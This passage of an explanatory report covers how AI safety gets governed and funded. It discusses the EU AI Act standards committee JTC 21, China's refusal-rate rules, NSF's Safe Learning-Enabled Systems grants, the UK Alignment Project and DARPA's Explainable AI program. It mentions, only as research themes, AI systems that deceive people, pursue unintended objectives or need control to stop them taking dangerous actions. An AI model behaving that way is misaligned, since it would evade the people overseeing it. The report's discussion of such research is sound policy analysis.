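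Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, and JTC 21 was divided over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 for it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, US technology companies pushed to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act well, because the standard is about organizations and the Act is about products. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. The experts eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keep what matched the law and change the rest. The dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

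The result was EN 18286, a quality management standard. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on October 14, 2025, and the public enquiry ran until January 22, 2026. The Commission cited the standard in October 2026, about three years and five months after its request. That was faster than the usual time for drafting and citation, which is at least 4.3 years.

EN 18286 fits the AI Act better than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it still focuses on how a company organizes itself, because that is what Article 17 regulates. Article 17 makes the Article 9 risk management system one part of the company's quality management. How much harm a company may accept is therefore mainly left to the risk management standard, which JTC 21 has not finished. Until the Commission cites that standard, a company can be presumed to comply with the law on quality management but not on risk management.

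Some of China's AI standards, by contrast, set numerical limits on model behavior. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services. Under these requirements, providers must test a model on a bank of at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is asked from a second bank of at least 500 acceptable ones. An auditor can check this by running the model. But the value of a measurable requirement depends on what it measures, and the questions to refuse include political ones that the Chinese government does not want answered.

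European committees are talking to their Chinese counterparts. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported that Hallensleben spoke at an AI standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026 and discussed possible cooperation with Chinese standards bodies on governance and testing. He predicted that standards work would move toward measurable quality and testing methods. The announcement does not mention a joint standard.

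### Who takes part

The best-known figure on JTC 21's membership comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up the 55% that the group reported. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for US companies, including Microsoft and IBM, which had four people each, as did Huawei. More than half worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee.

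The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. They acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone on it. They saw no reason to assume that the method favored any group, but it may overrepresent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, and miss civil servants, who may not have a profile. The 55% figure also depends on counting every consultant as part of industry. That is often reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it because consultants do not have to say publicly whom they represent.

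The size of the committee is uncertain. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says more than 300, and Hennessy and Mügge cite over 1,000. The figures may cover different groups, such as people who attend and people with access to documents. The 143 could be anywhere from about a seventh of the committee to most of it.

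The European Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still provided most participants. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The later figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or the people who answered may have differed from those who did not. The figure could also depend heavily on whether a self-employed consultant counts as independent. No official record can settle this, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person.

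ETUC and Small Business Standards started the inclusiveness group in January 2023 in response to the imbalance. It meets monthly, publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and has proposed ways to widen participation. Although Small Business Standards has no vote, it also holds the powerful post of convenor in the working group responsible for the risk management, quality management and compliance-checking standards. Money remains a problem. The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is only a part. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

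Defenders of the process reply that industry has the expertise. The Commission argues that translating law into specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies will be the main users of the result. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This argument has some merit, since in November 2025 Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts, and excluding many of the remaining ones would not help. But expertise is much more relevant to some questions than to others. An engineer at an AI company may know best how to log a system's decisions, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections a loan applicant should have to accept.

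Since 2022, EU law has allowed only representatives of national standards bodies to take decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This is a safeguard against company control, but its strength depends on who sits on the mirror committees, which form each country's position. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm can usually join only the German one. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must convey the agreed national position, but they can help form it.

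Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Agendas, minutes and the experts' employers remain largely hidden from the public.

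### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025, the requested standards were months overdue. On October 14–16, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC adopted what it called exceptional measures. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC may now publish it without a formal vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the finished drafts for information and final comments.

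Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, described this as abandoning the consensus process, which somewhat overstates it because the enquiry, the first national vote and the working groups' comments all remain. But the change does shift power. A national body that dislikes the changes made after the enquiry can normally vote against the revised text, and it may lose that chance without a formal vote. Small groups of active experts also favor organizations that can afford to keep someone constantly involved. Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the chair wrote an implementation plan that took their concerns into account.

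ISO and IEC reacted within days. Their AI committee decided not to develop two of the standards in parallel with the Europeans, and the United States and others opposed European leadership of the work, Bertuzzi reported. Parallel development lets one text become both an international and a European standard, so companies don't have to follow two different ones. About 40% of cited European standards are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts, according to ECOS. Separate development could mean more work for companies that sell worldwide, but it could also make it easier for JTC 21 to depart from international wording that does not fit European law, as it did with the definition of risk.

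Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and suggest that if the Commission pressed for them, it went well beyond its proper role. Commission officials publicly supported the measures at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November, but this support came after the decision and is weak evidence that the Commission caused it.

### Postponed duties and unfinished drafts

The lack of standards also led the EU to change the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI until standards and other support were available. The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set fixed dates instead. Most of the duties for systems in eight listed areas, such as employment and education, will now apply from December 2, 2027 rather than August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already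 cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

The delay had a reasonable purpose, since without it companies would have had to meet the duties before any standard could give them a presumption of compliance. But slow work in a private committee also helped postpone legal protections for the public by 12 to 16 months. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO and IEC. They offered no proof, and a shortage of experts and the difficulty of the subject could explain much of the committee's slow progress.

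The table gives the state of the main European texts in July 2026, with the October citation added.

| Text | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; the Commission cited it in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, after more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development as three separate texts |
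| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development; it had no working draft in December 2025 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development; it had no working draft in December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development; the experts began a full rewrite after a Commission review |
| prEN 18285 | Checking compliance | In development, with a relaunched editorial team |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | In development |

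EN 18286 took about a year to go from agreement in the working group to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, its working group has to agree on a text by about the end of 2026 for companies to rely on it in December 2027. The same deadline applies to the other drafts. If the standards are late, the Commission can issue guidance or write "common specifications", its own substitute for a standard. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify when it may use common specifications and to let companies rely on interim results, according to The Brussels Times.

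Part 3 of prEN 18229, on human oversight, is the most important text for the researchers who want AI systems to hand over to a human. In December 2025, human oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency, and a second draft covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, human oversight had its own text, and accuracy and robustness no longer appeared in any prEN 18229 title on Luxembourg's list, although that list covers only major projects and the subject may have moved elsewhere. The separate text gives the researchers a clear place to propose that a system "shall" hand over when unsure. They would still need to specify how unsure it has to be, give auditors a reproducible test, and persuade enough national bodies to vote for the requirement.

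## How science agencies decide which safety research gets done

A committee can't require AI systems to hand over to a human when unsure until researchers work out how to tell when a system is unsure. Companies do some of this research, but university researchers usually need a grant. In the United States, they often apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose officials make several important choices before any reviewer sees a proposal.

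### The path of an NSF grant

The White House requests an amount for NSF, Congress decides how much to provide, and NSF divides most of it among its directorates, which are departments for fields such as biology and computer science. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, the request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) prioritized AI, quantum information science and the directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products.

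NSF officials then write the solicitation, which sets the topic, the number and size of the grants, who may apply and what each proposal must contain. If a proposal breaks these rules, they can return it without sending it to reviewers. Researchers can also apply to broad programs that let them choose the topic, but there they compete with everyone else in their field.

Reviewers judge every proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. For both criteria, they consider how original the idea is, how sound the plan is, how well qualified the team is and whether it has adequate resources. Individual reviewers send in written opinions, and a panel may meet to discuss the proposals. The program officer weighs their advice and recommends a decision to the division director. If the director agrees,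 the grants office checks the business side and commits the money.

So the reviewers only advise, on topics that officials have already chosen. The staff memo that lowered the minimum number of reviews, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), reduced their role further. It encouraged program officers to drop low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion and announced that panelists would lose the right to ask for one. Panel summaries should now usually be three to five sentences long, which saves time but leaves a less detailed record of why a panel rejected an idea. The memo also mentions that NSF's chief science officer will give final sign-off on recommended awards, to make sure they fit a presidential order on grant oversight.

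### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for an AI safety program in a solicitation titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Under the solicitation, NSF planned to spend $20 million on two rounds of funding, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Each round would fund about nine projects, with up to five smaller ones receiving at most $800,000 each over three years and up to four larger ones receiving at most $1.5 million each over four years.

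NSF made unusually specific demands. Suppose a team wanted an AI model that reads X-rays to pass doubtful scans to a radiologist. The team would have had to:

1. describe the parts of the system that learn, and justify using them;
2. state in plain English what "safe" means, for example that the model hands over at least 99% of the scans it would have misread;
3. explain why this property is critical;
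4. list the conditions under which it holds, such as which scanners and which patients;
5. provide an at least partly automated way to measure how far the system has the property;
6. check all this through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with real systems.

NSF would return a proposal for a larger project unread unless it included experiments on an actual system. That requirement would be hard to meet with paperwork alone, which is a clear advantage over a management-system standard. NSF also argued that a score on a fixed set of test cases, the kind of test that DARPA and NIST had made normal, gives only limited assurance about a system under conditions nobody has seen before.

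The solicitation also excluded projects that applied existing methods without addressing safety, projects that presented better accuracy as a safety improvement, and research on securing systems against adversaries. A person who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is an adversary, so a project to prevent this would probably have been excluded. NSF has funded computer security research through other programs, so it may have left this work to them rather than judged such attacks unimportant.

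NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or just under $1 million each, but didn't say which round they came from. NSF slightly exceeded its plan for the round if they all came from one, but awarded little more than half the money it had planned if they came from both.

Five of the 11 projects dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Four developed general methods, such as ways to detect data unlike a system's training data. Only two were clearly about generative AI, the kind used in chatbots. One was at Harvard and the other was at UCLA and the University of Illinois. The solicitation had also invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss, but NSF's short project descriptions don't mention any such work.

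One likely reason is the demand for precise guarantees. An engineer can specify that a car must stay two meters from a pedestrian, but defining precisely what a chatbot should never do is much harder. The solicitation did accept experimental evidence in place of a proof, so it did not exclude chatbot projects. Few people may have proposed them, but outsiders can't check because NSF does not publish the proposals it declines.

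### What a private partner's money changed

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, gave NSF $5 million for the program as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation, as its partners. The $5 million would be a quarter of the program's budget if the $20 million includes it, and a fifth if it was additional.

NSF's rules left its partners little room to favor a particular team. Partners could observe the review and read panel summaries and anonymized reviews, but NSF ran the review and made the award decisions. Partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

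A partner could have had far more influence earlier, when NSF was deciding whether to have such a program and what to put in the call. NSF wrote that the program built on the "joint goals" of all three organizations. Its examples of unsafe behavior included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is a central worry for people concerned about advanced AI, but a less obvious one for someone who runs a power grid. Open Philanthropy may have asked for this wording, or an NSF program officer may have had the same worry. An early draft or correspondence between the two organizations could show which.

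It is also unclear whether NSF would have run the program without the donation. It seems clear, though, that the donation did not secure a permanent place for the topic. NSF has archived the solicitation and did not add a third round to the two it had planned. The closest thing to a successor is AI Forge, a joint program with DARPA and NIST for which NSF lists AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness as themes. Another recent NSF invitation, *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, is about using AI to speed up science.

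### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that announces $20 million for safety presumably hopes to attract some researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also publishes targeted calls on particular diseases, populations or methods.

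Myers used NIH records from the 2000s to see which scientists applied to which funding calls. He compared how much their decisions depended on the money on offer and on how similar the call was to their earlier work. From this he could estimate roughly how much more money it takes to get scientists to apply for work less similar to their own. His model also allowed for competition, since a scientist may stay away from a generous call if everyone else is likely to apply.

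Similarity to the topic mattered much more than money. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Even a scientist at the 80th percentile is closer to the topic than most, so targeted calls appeal mainly to a small group already doing almost the same thing.

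In a 2018 working paper, Myers put the cost of getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, which he called a "qualitatively small difference", at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract of the published version omits the figure and calls the amount only substantial.

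A smaller project in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could receive at most about $267,000 a year, and a larger one $375,000. Myers's extra $1 million a year is roughly three to four times those amounts. At that rate, the planned $20 million could have paid fewer than seven scientists to change direction slightly for three years.

This calculation is only a rough guide. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and technicians, while a computer scientist may need little more than new data and some reading, so switching should cost less. Much of a typical computer science grant also pays doctoral students, who have no established topic to abandon. Interest in AI safety was growing for other reasons in 2023, so some researchers may have wanted to switch anyway and needed only a modest grant. But AI companies can offer researchers far more money than NSF can, which draws some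 of them away from the topics NSF wants studied.

Even if the true price is a tenth of Myers's figure, a call of this size would mostly pay people who already worked in related fields. That fits the list of winners, where robotics, control and other established engineering fields are prominent. The money may still have been well spent. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A grant can also keep a researcher on a safety topic they would otherwise have left, an effect his method was not designed to measure.

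### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a somewhat larger fund, the Alignment Project, under very different rules. It pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. These questions match the concerns behind Open Philanthropy's grant much more closely than most of the projects NSF chose.

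The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor" assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the revised proposals. Most projects should last six months to two years, and AISI normally pays monthly, after the work, if the team has reported on its milestones. In this respect the fund is more like DARPA than NSF. A sponsor can help a mathematician who has never worked on AI write a useful proposal, but can also steer it toward what AISI already believes.

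Companies have a bigger role than the private partners had at NSF. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Each funder may score full applications by its own criteria. The companies know which problems occur in practice and can provide computing power that universities lack. But the rules would also let a company give a low score to a project likely to show that the company's own safety method fails, though no one has shown that this has happened. OpenAI and Microsoft joined only after the call had closed, so they could not have influenced its wording as members of the coalition.

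The list of winners suggests that funders can bring in new researchers more cheaply than by paying them to change direction. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and incentives affect behavior, and their project applies the tools of that field to AI, so they did not have to become computer scientists. A call that describes a problem and accepts any method may therefore attract more researchers than one would expect from Myers's figures, because more of them can count their existing work as close to it.

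UK AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, that directly addresses Myers's question. It offers up to £200,000 per project for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right test, though applicants have an incentive to claim they pass it.

The Alignment Project may turn out to be as temporary as NSF's program. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. Applications were still closed when a later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who left a secure topic in 2025 for a one-year alignment grant now has to look elsewhere for the next grant.

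### NSF's budget and its AI institutes

NSF had shrunk to 65% of its February 2025 staff, mostly because people had accepted an offer to resign, according to *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026). The agency made 8,377 grants in fiscal year 2025, a drop of 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), an organization of medical and biological engineers.

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, but that doesn't guarantee the money will reach researchers. The New York Times reported in October that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion meant for research over the previous year, about a fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026).

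Money also moved within the agency. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's research account was the same in 2024 and 2026, at $7.18 billion, while TIP's share of it grew by 46%. The six older research directorates, which include computer science, together lost 16%. Each fell by more than 5%, although Congress had said none should. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems belonged to the computer science directorate, so any new program like it would have to compete for less money.

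The White House asked for $3.96 billion for NSF for 2027. AAU, an association of research universities, describes this as a 54% cut that would also affect AI programs. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* also proposes closing the agency's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences and moving some of its grants elsewhere. Social scientists study how people behave when an AI model hands work over to them. A radiologist who receives doubtful scans from a model, for example, may trust the model too much, or get tired of the interruptions and start approving everything. A handover rule that ignores such behavior could fail even if the software works perfectly.

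Congress has not accepted these plans so far. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators drafting the budget want a modest increase for NSF, while their House counterparts want a 20% cut. The funding deadline is December 11.

NSF has protected AI funding better than funding for most subjects, but AI funding doesn't necessarily pay for safety research. In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million, with Capital One and Intel, for five AI research institutes and a hub to connect them. The institutes work on new materials, the foundations of machine learning, classroom teaching, molecule design, and AI assistants. On average, each institute receives up to $20 million, as much as NSF planned for the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Safety appears in the announcement mainly as one aim of the Brown University-led institute for AI assistants, which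 is meant to make them "safer, more effective, and better able to adapt to individual user needs".

NSF's AI budget shows the same change. According to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the computer science directorate had $342 million of the agency's $636 million for AI in 2024, or 54%. The 2026 request would give it $285 million of $655 million, or 43%, and increase funding for biology, the geosciences, mathematics and physics. Some scientists in those fields will study AI itself, but many will use it as a tool. Using it as a tool helps science but does little to establish when an AI system should hand over to a human.

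### Safety's share of the money

NSF does not publish a figure for AI safety spending, so any estimate depends on what one counts as AI safety. The table compares three such estimates with the $636 million NSF planned to spend on AI in 2024.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The planned yearly budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million | 1.6% |
| The same, without half of Open Philanthropy's $5 million, if NSF had included it | $7.5 million | 1.2% |
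| Only the two projects on generative AI, at the average project size | About $2 million | 0.3% |

A reasonable estimate is that NSF reserved between 1% and 2% of its AI money for safety while the program lasted. Its total spending on safety was certainly higher, because NSF also funds work on explaining AI decisions and making them more robust, which many people would call safety research. NSF gives no separate total for that work. This method of estimating would also put the share at zero as soon as the program ended, even though researchers were still spending their grants.

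The share of AI institute funding that went to safety depends on what counts as safety research, so someone can choose a definition to support the claim that governments neglect safety or the claim that they don't. Safety received something like a fifth of the 2025 round if the whole Brown institute counts because its assistants are supposed to be safer, but nothing if an institute counts only when safety is its main purpose.

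Private money is also small compared with NSF's AI budget. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the British fund opened. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The estimate excludes the AI companies' own safety research, which may be much larger.

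### Whether peer review helps unfamiliar ideas

Scientists usually defend peer review as protection against officials and donors who want particular results. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for example, outside experts compared the proposals and the partners could only watch. Reviewers can also support a topic that doesn't interest the current administration. Without them, a team trying to show that a popular kind of AI system is unsafe would depend entirely on the goodwill of officials, some of whom may be promoting it.

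Reviewers tend to come from established fields, and they have to judge whether a team has the qualifications and resources for the work. A well-known robotics laboratory can easily show both. Someone with a new idea about why language models deceive people may have no laboratory and few papers on the subject, and the review panel may include nobody who knows the subject well.

Panels can also favor proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers each give one proposal 4 points out of 5, and give another 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, for an average of 3.8. If the panel follows the averages, the first proposal wins, although three reviewers thought the second was outstanding.

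NSF's leadership accepts this criticism. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who is performing the duties of NSF's director, announced experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel might reject. He also promised fewer and simpler calls for proposals, a balance between topics chosen by researchers and by NSF, and the option of grants lasting five years or more. When NSF sets a direction, he wrote, it will specify the objective but never the method.

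Golden Tickets seem worth trying for safety research, where experts disagree about which problems are real. They also leave more of the decision to outside scientists than the other recent changes do. The 2025 memo gave program officers more discretion, and the draft rules of July 2026 would add a review by senior leadership. Either change could let an official save an unusual proposal that a cautious panel would turn down, but the official could just as easily reject a proposal that every reviewer liked.

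Broader calls for proposals both help and hurt researchers who want AI systems to hand over decisions when unsure. These researchers can propose their project without waiting for another safety solicitation, and a longer grant would give them time to test it in a hospital. But they would have no reserved money and would compete with proposals from across computer science. Their best chance may be to present the work as a statistical or medical problem that reviewers already know. That could win them the grant, but it would also push the project toward questions that researchers in those fields already study.

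## What a research program manager can decide alone

Researchers who want AI systems to hand over to a human when unsure may have to reshape their project at NSF until a review panel recognizes it. At DARPA, they would first have to interest one program manager. If the manager likes the idea and the agency's director agrees, it can become a program with a dozen teams and tens of millions of dollars in funding.

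### The questions a manager has to answer

Program managers usually stay at DARPA for three to five years, according to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. "Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," said Matt Turek, deputy director of its information office, in a public interview (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He said the agency's ideas come mostly from the bottom up. Typically, the armed forces tell a manager what they want to be able to do, researchers say what is becoming possible, and the manager designs a program that connects the two. The manager then has to persuade the head of one of six technical offices, then the agency's director.

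George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions that managers still have to answer to get approval. The answers in the table are for a hypothetical program on handing over.

| Heilmeier's question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Make image-analysis software pass a picture to a human when it would probably misread it |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | The software reports its confidence, but it is often confident when wrong |
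| What is new, and why should it work? | Train the software on pictures unlike those it will normally see |
| Who cares? | Analysts who now check every picture could check only the doubtful ones |
| What are the risks? | The software may hand over so often that analysts stop paying attention |
| What will it cost? | $40 million |
| How long will it take? | Four years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Hand over 80% of its errors after two years and 95% after four, without handing over more than 10% of all pictures |

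The exams probably influence the research most, because the teams will work toward those numbers. If the manager forgot the 10% limit, a team could pass by handing over every picture.

### From the call for proposals to the power to stop

DARPA then publishes a broad agency announcement, its usual form of solicitation, which describes a problem and invites different ways of solving it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) let applicants send a short abstract first to learn whether the agency was interested. DARPA judged full proposals on scientific merit, relevance to its mission and realistic costs, in that order. It could consult outside experts but did not have to follow their advice. It reserved the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals, or only part of one, and warned that a proposal could meet the criteria and still get no funding. This lets a manager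 choose teams that try different approaches, even if the best-written proposals all take the same one.

The manager stays in charge after the contracts start. Jackel, the former manager of robotics programs, reported to DARPA's leadership about once a year on each program and otherwise had nearly full autonomy. He suggested methods to his teams, helped plan the tests and watched the robots in the desert. Teams that missed their milestones could lose their funding.

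DARPA used this power in the 1980s, in a program to build a self-driving vehicle. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) describes how the main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed the agency to define exact intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as possible. Many university researchers wrote algorithms that were interesting but often failed in a real vehicle. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta at the end of the first phase and continued the work mainly with Carnegie Mellon University, which could do both the research and the engineering. A neutral scorer alone would not have solved the problem, because the contractor was passing its tests. Someone with the authority to act had to notice that the tests no longer measured what DARPA wanted.

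### Directors and procurement law

How much a manager can decide depends a lot on who runs the agency. Anthony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, gave unusually strong direction, according to Cheney and Van Atta. Gilliam writes that before a program could start, Tether often required a "budget wedge", a formal promise by the Army, Navy or Air Force to take over the funding if the research met agreed benchmarks. When he required one, a manager with a good idea for making AI hand over control when unsure would also have needed a military service willing to commit money years in advance.

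Other directors gave program managers more freedom. In the 1980s, DARPA's computing office went ahead with the self-driving vehicle even though the Army had shown little interest in it. But even in that office's early decades, the office director often chose the goals and the managers decided only how to reach them. Managers could also run ambitious programs under Tether. Geoff Ling ran one on artificial arms that users could control through their nerves, which suited Tether because he wanted results for the current war. Cheney and Van Atta warn that they did not study a random sample of programs, and several of the people they interviewed considered their own program atypical.

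Procurement law is the other main limit. In the 1960s and 1970s, a manager could phone a researcher, agree on a project and approve the proposal almost as soon as it arrived. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required formal competition for far more contracts and restricted contact between officials and potential bidders. Stephen Squires at DARPA devised a looser call for proposals that preserved some of the old flexibility and evolved into the broad agency announcement.

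Managers disagreed about how much harm the law did. Paul Losleben had twice his earlier budget but said he was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program". Ronald Ohlander, whose budget grew from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money helped more than the paperwork hurt. The old system was also unfair in its own way, and computer science departments outside DARPA's circle complained that managers overlooked them. A researcher with an unusual safety idea and no contacts at the agency is probably better off with a public call for proposals.

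### Why "explainable" and not "interpretable"

DARPA formulated the Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. David Gunning, the program manager, started from the problem that the most accurate machine learning systems were also the hardest to understand. For instance, software might recommend that an intelligence analyst investigate a particular truck without giving a reason, and the analyst would have to decide whether to believe the recommendation.

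In the announcement, "interpretable models" were only one of three approaches that a team could take:

- Deep explanation: change a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to describe what the first one does.
- Interpretable models: use a different kind of model whose structure people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.
- Model induction: treat the model as a black box, try many inputs, and build a simpler model that approximately reproduces its answers.

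Gunning and Aha later wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that they chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because the aim was to help people understand AI through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. The word therefore made users' understanding part of the problem, along with the model itself. It also gave the program a natural reason to fund psychologists, which a program on interpretable models might not have done.

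The choice had a drawback, because an explanation of an opaque model can be wrong. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants mainly because of their postal code, while a simpler model built to explain it attributes most rejections to low income. The explanation may match most of the decisions and still mislead the loan officer about the reasons for them. If the bank's model were a short list of rules instead, the officer could read the real reason.

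Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this objection in a 2019 article urging people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She also disputed the program's assumption that more accurate models are less explainable. Gunning had illustrated that assumption with a graph he labeled "notional", meaning it did not show measurements. DARPA did fund work on interpretable models, and its announcement cited a method Rudin had helped develop. But if she is right that interpretable models are often just as accurate, the program should have given them a larger role.

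### Two problem areas and five measures

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for potential applicants, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA funded 11, plus a team of psychologists. At those prices, the 11 teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, well above the $20 million that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Each team had to combine specialists in machine learning with specialists in how people use computers.

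Each team worked on data analysis, autonomy, or both. In data analysis, software picks out events of interest from video and other material, and an analyst decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a system such as a drone learns to carry out simulated missions, and an operator decides when to use it. DARPA chose these areas because they matched two major branches of machine learning and two military needs. In both, the explanation is for the person who uses the system. The tests left out the people the system watches or judges, although they may have the strongest interest in knowing why it singled them out.

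Gunning proposed five kinds of measurement.

| Measure | What the evaluators would want to know |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Can users say what the system does well or badly, and predict what it will do next? |
| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Trust | Do users rely on the system when they should, and not otherwise? |
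| Correctability | Can users find and correct its errors? (extra credit) |

An explanation's clarity rating can differ greatly from its effect on decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An analyst who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions. A good explanation might lead her to reject 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 5 of the 80 right ones, for a total of 90 correct decisions. With a fluent but empty explanation, she might accept everything again and make only 80 correct decisions, but could still rate the explanation highly for clarity.

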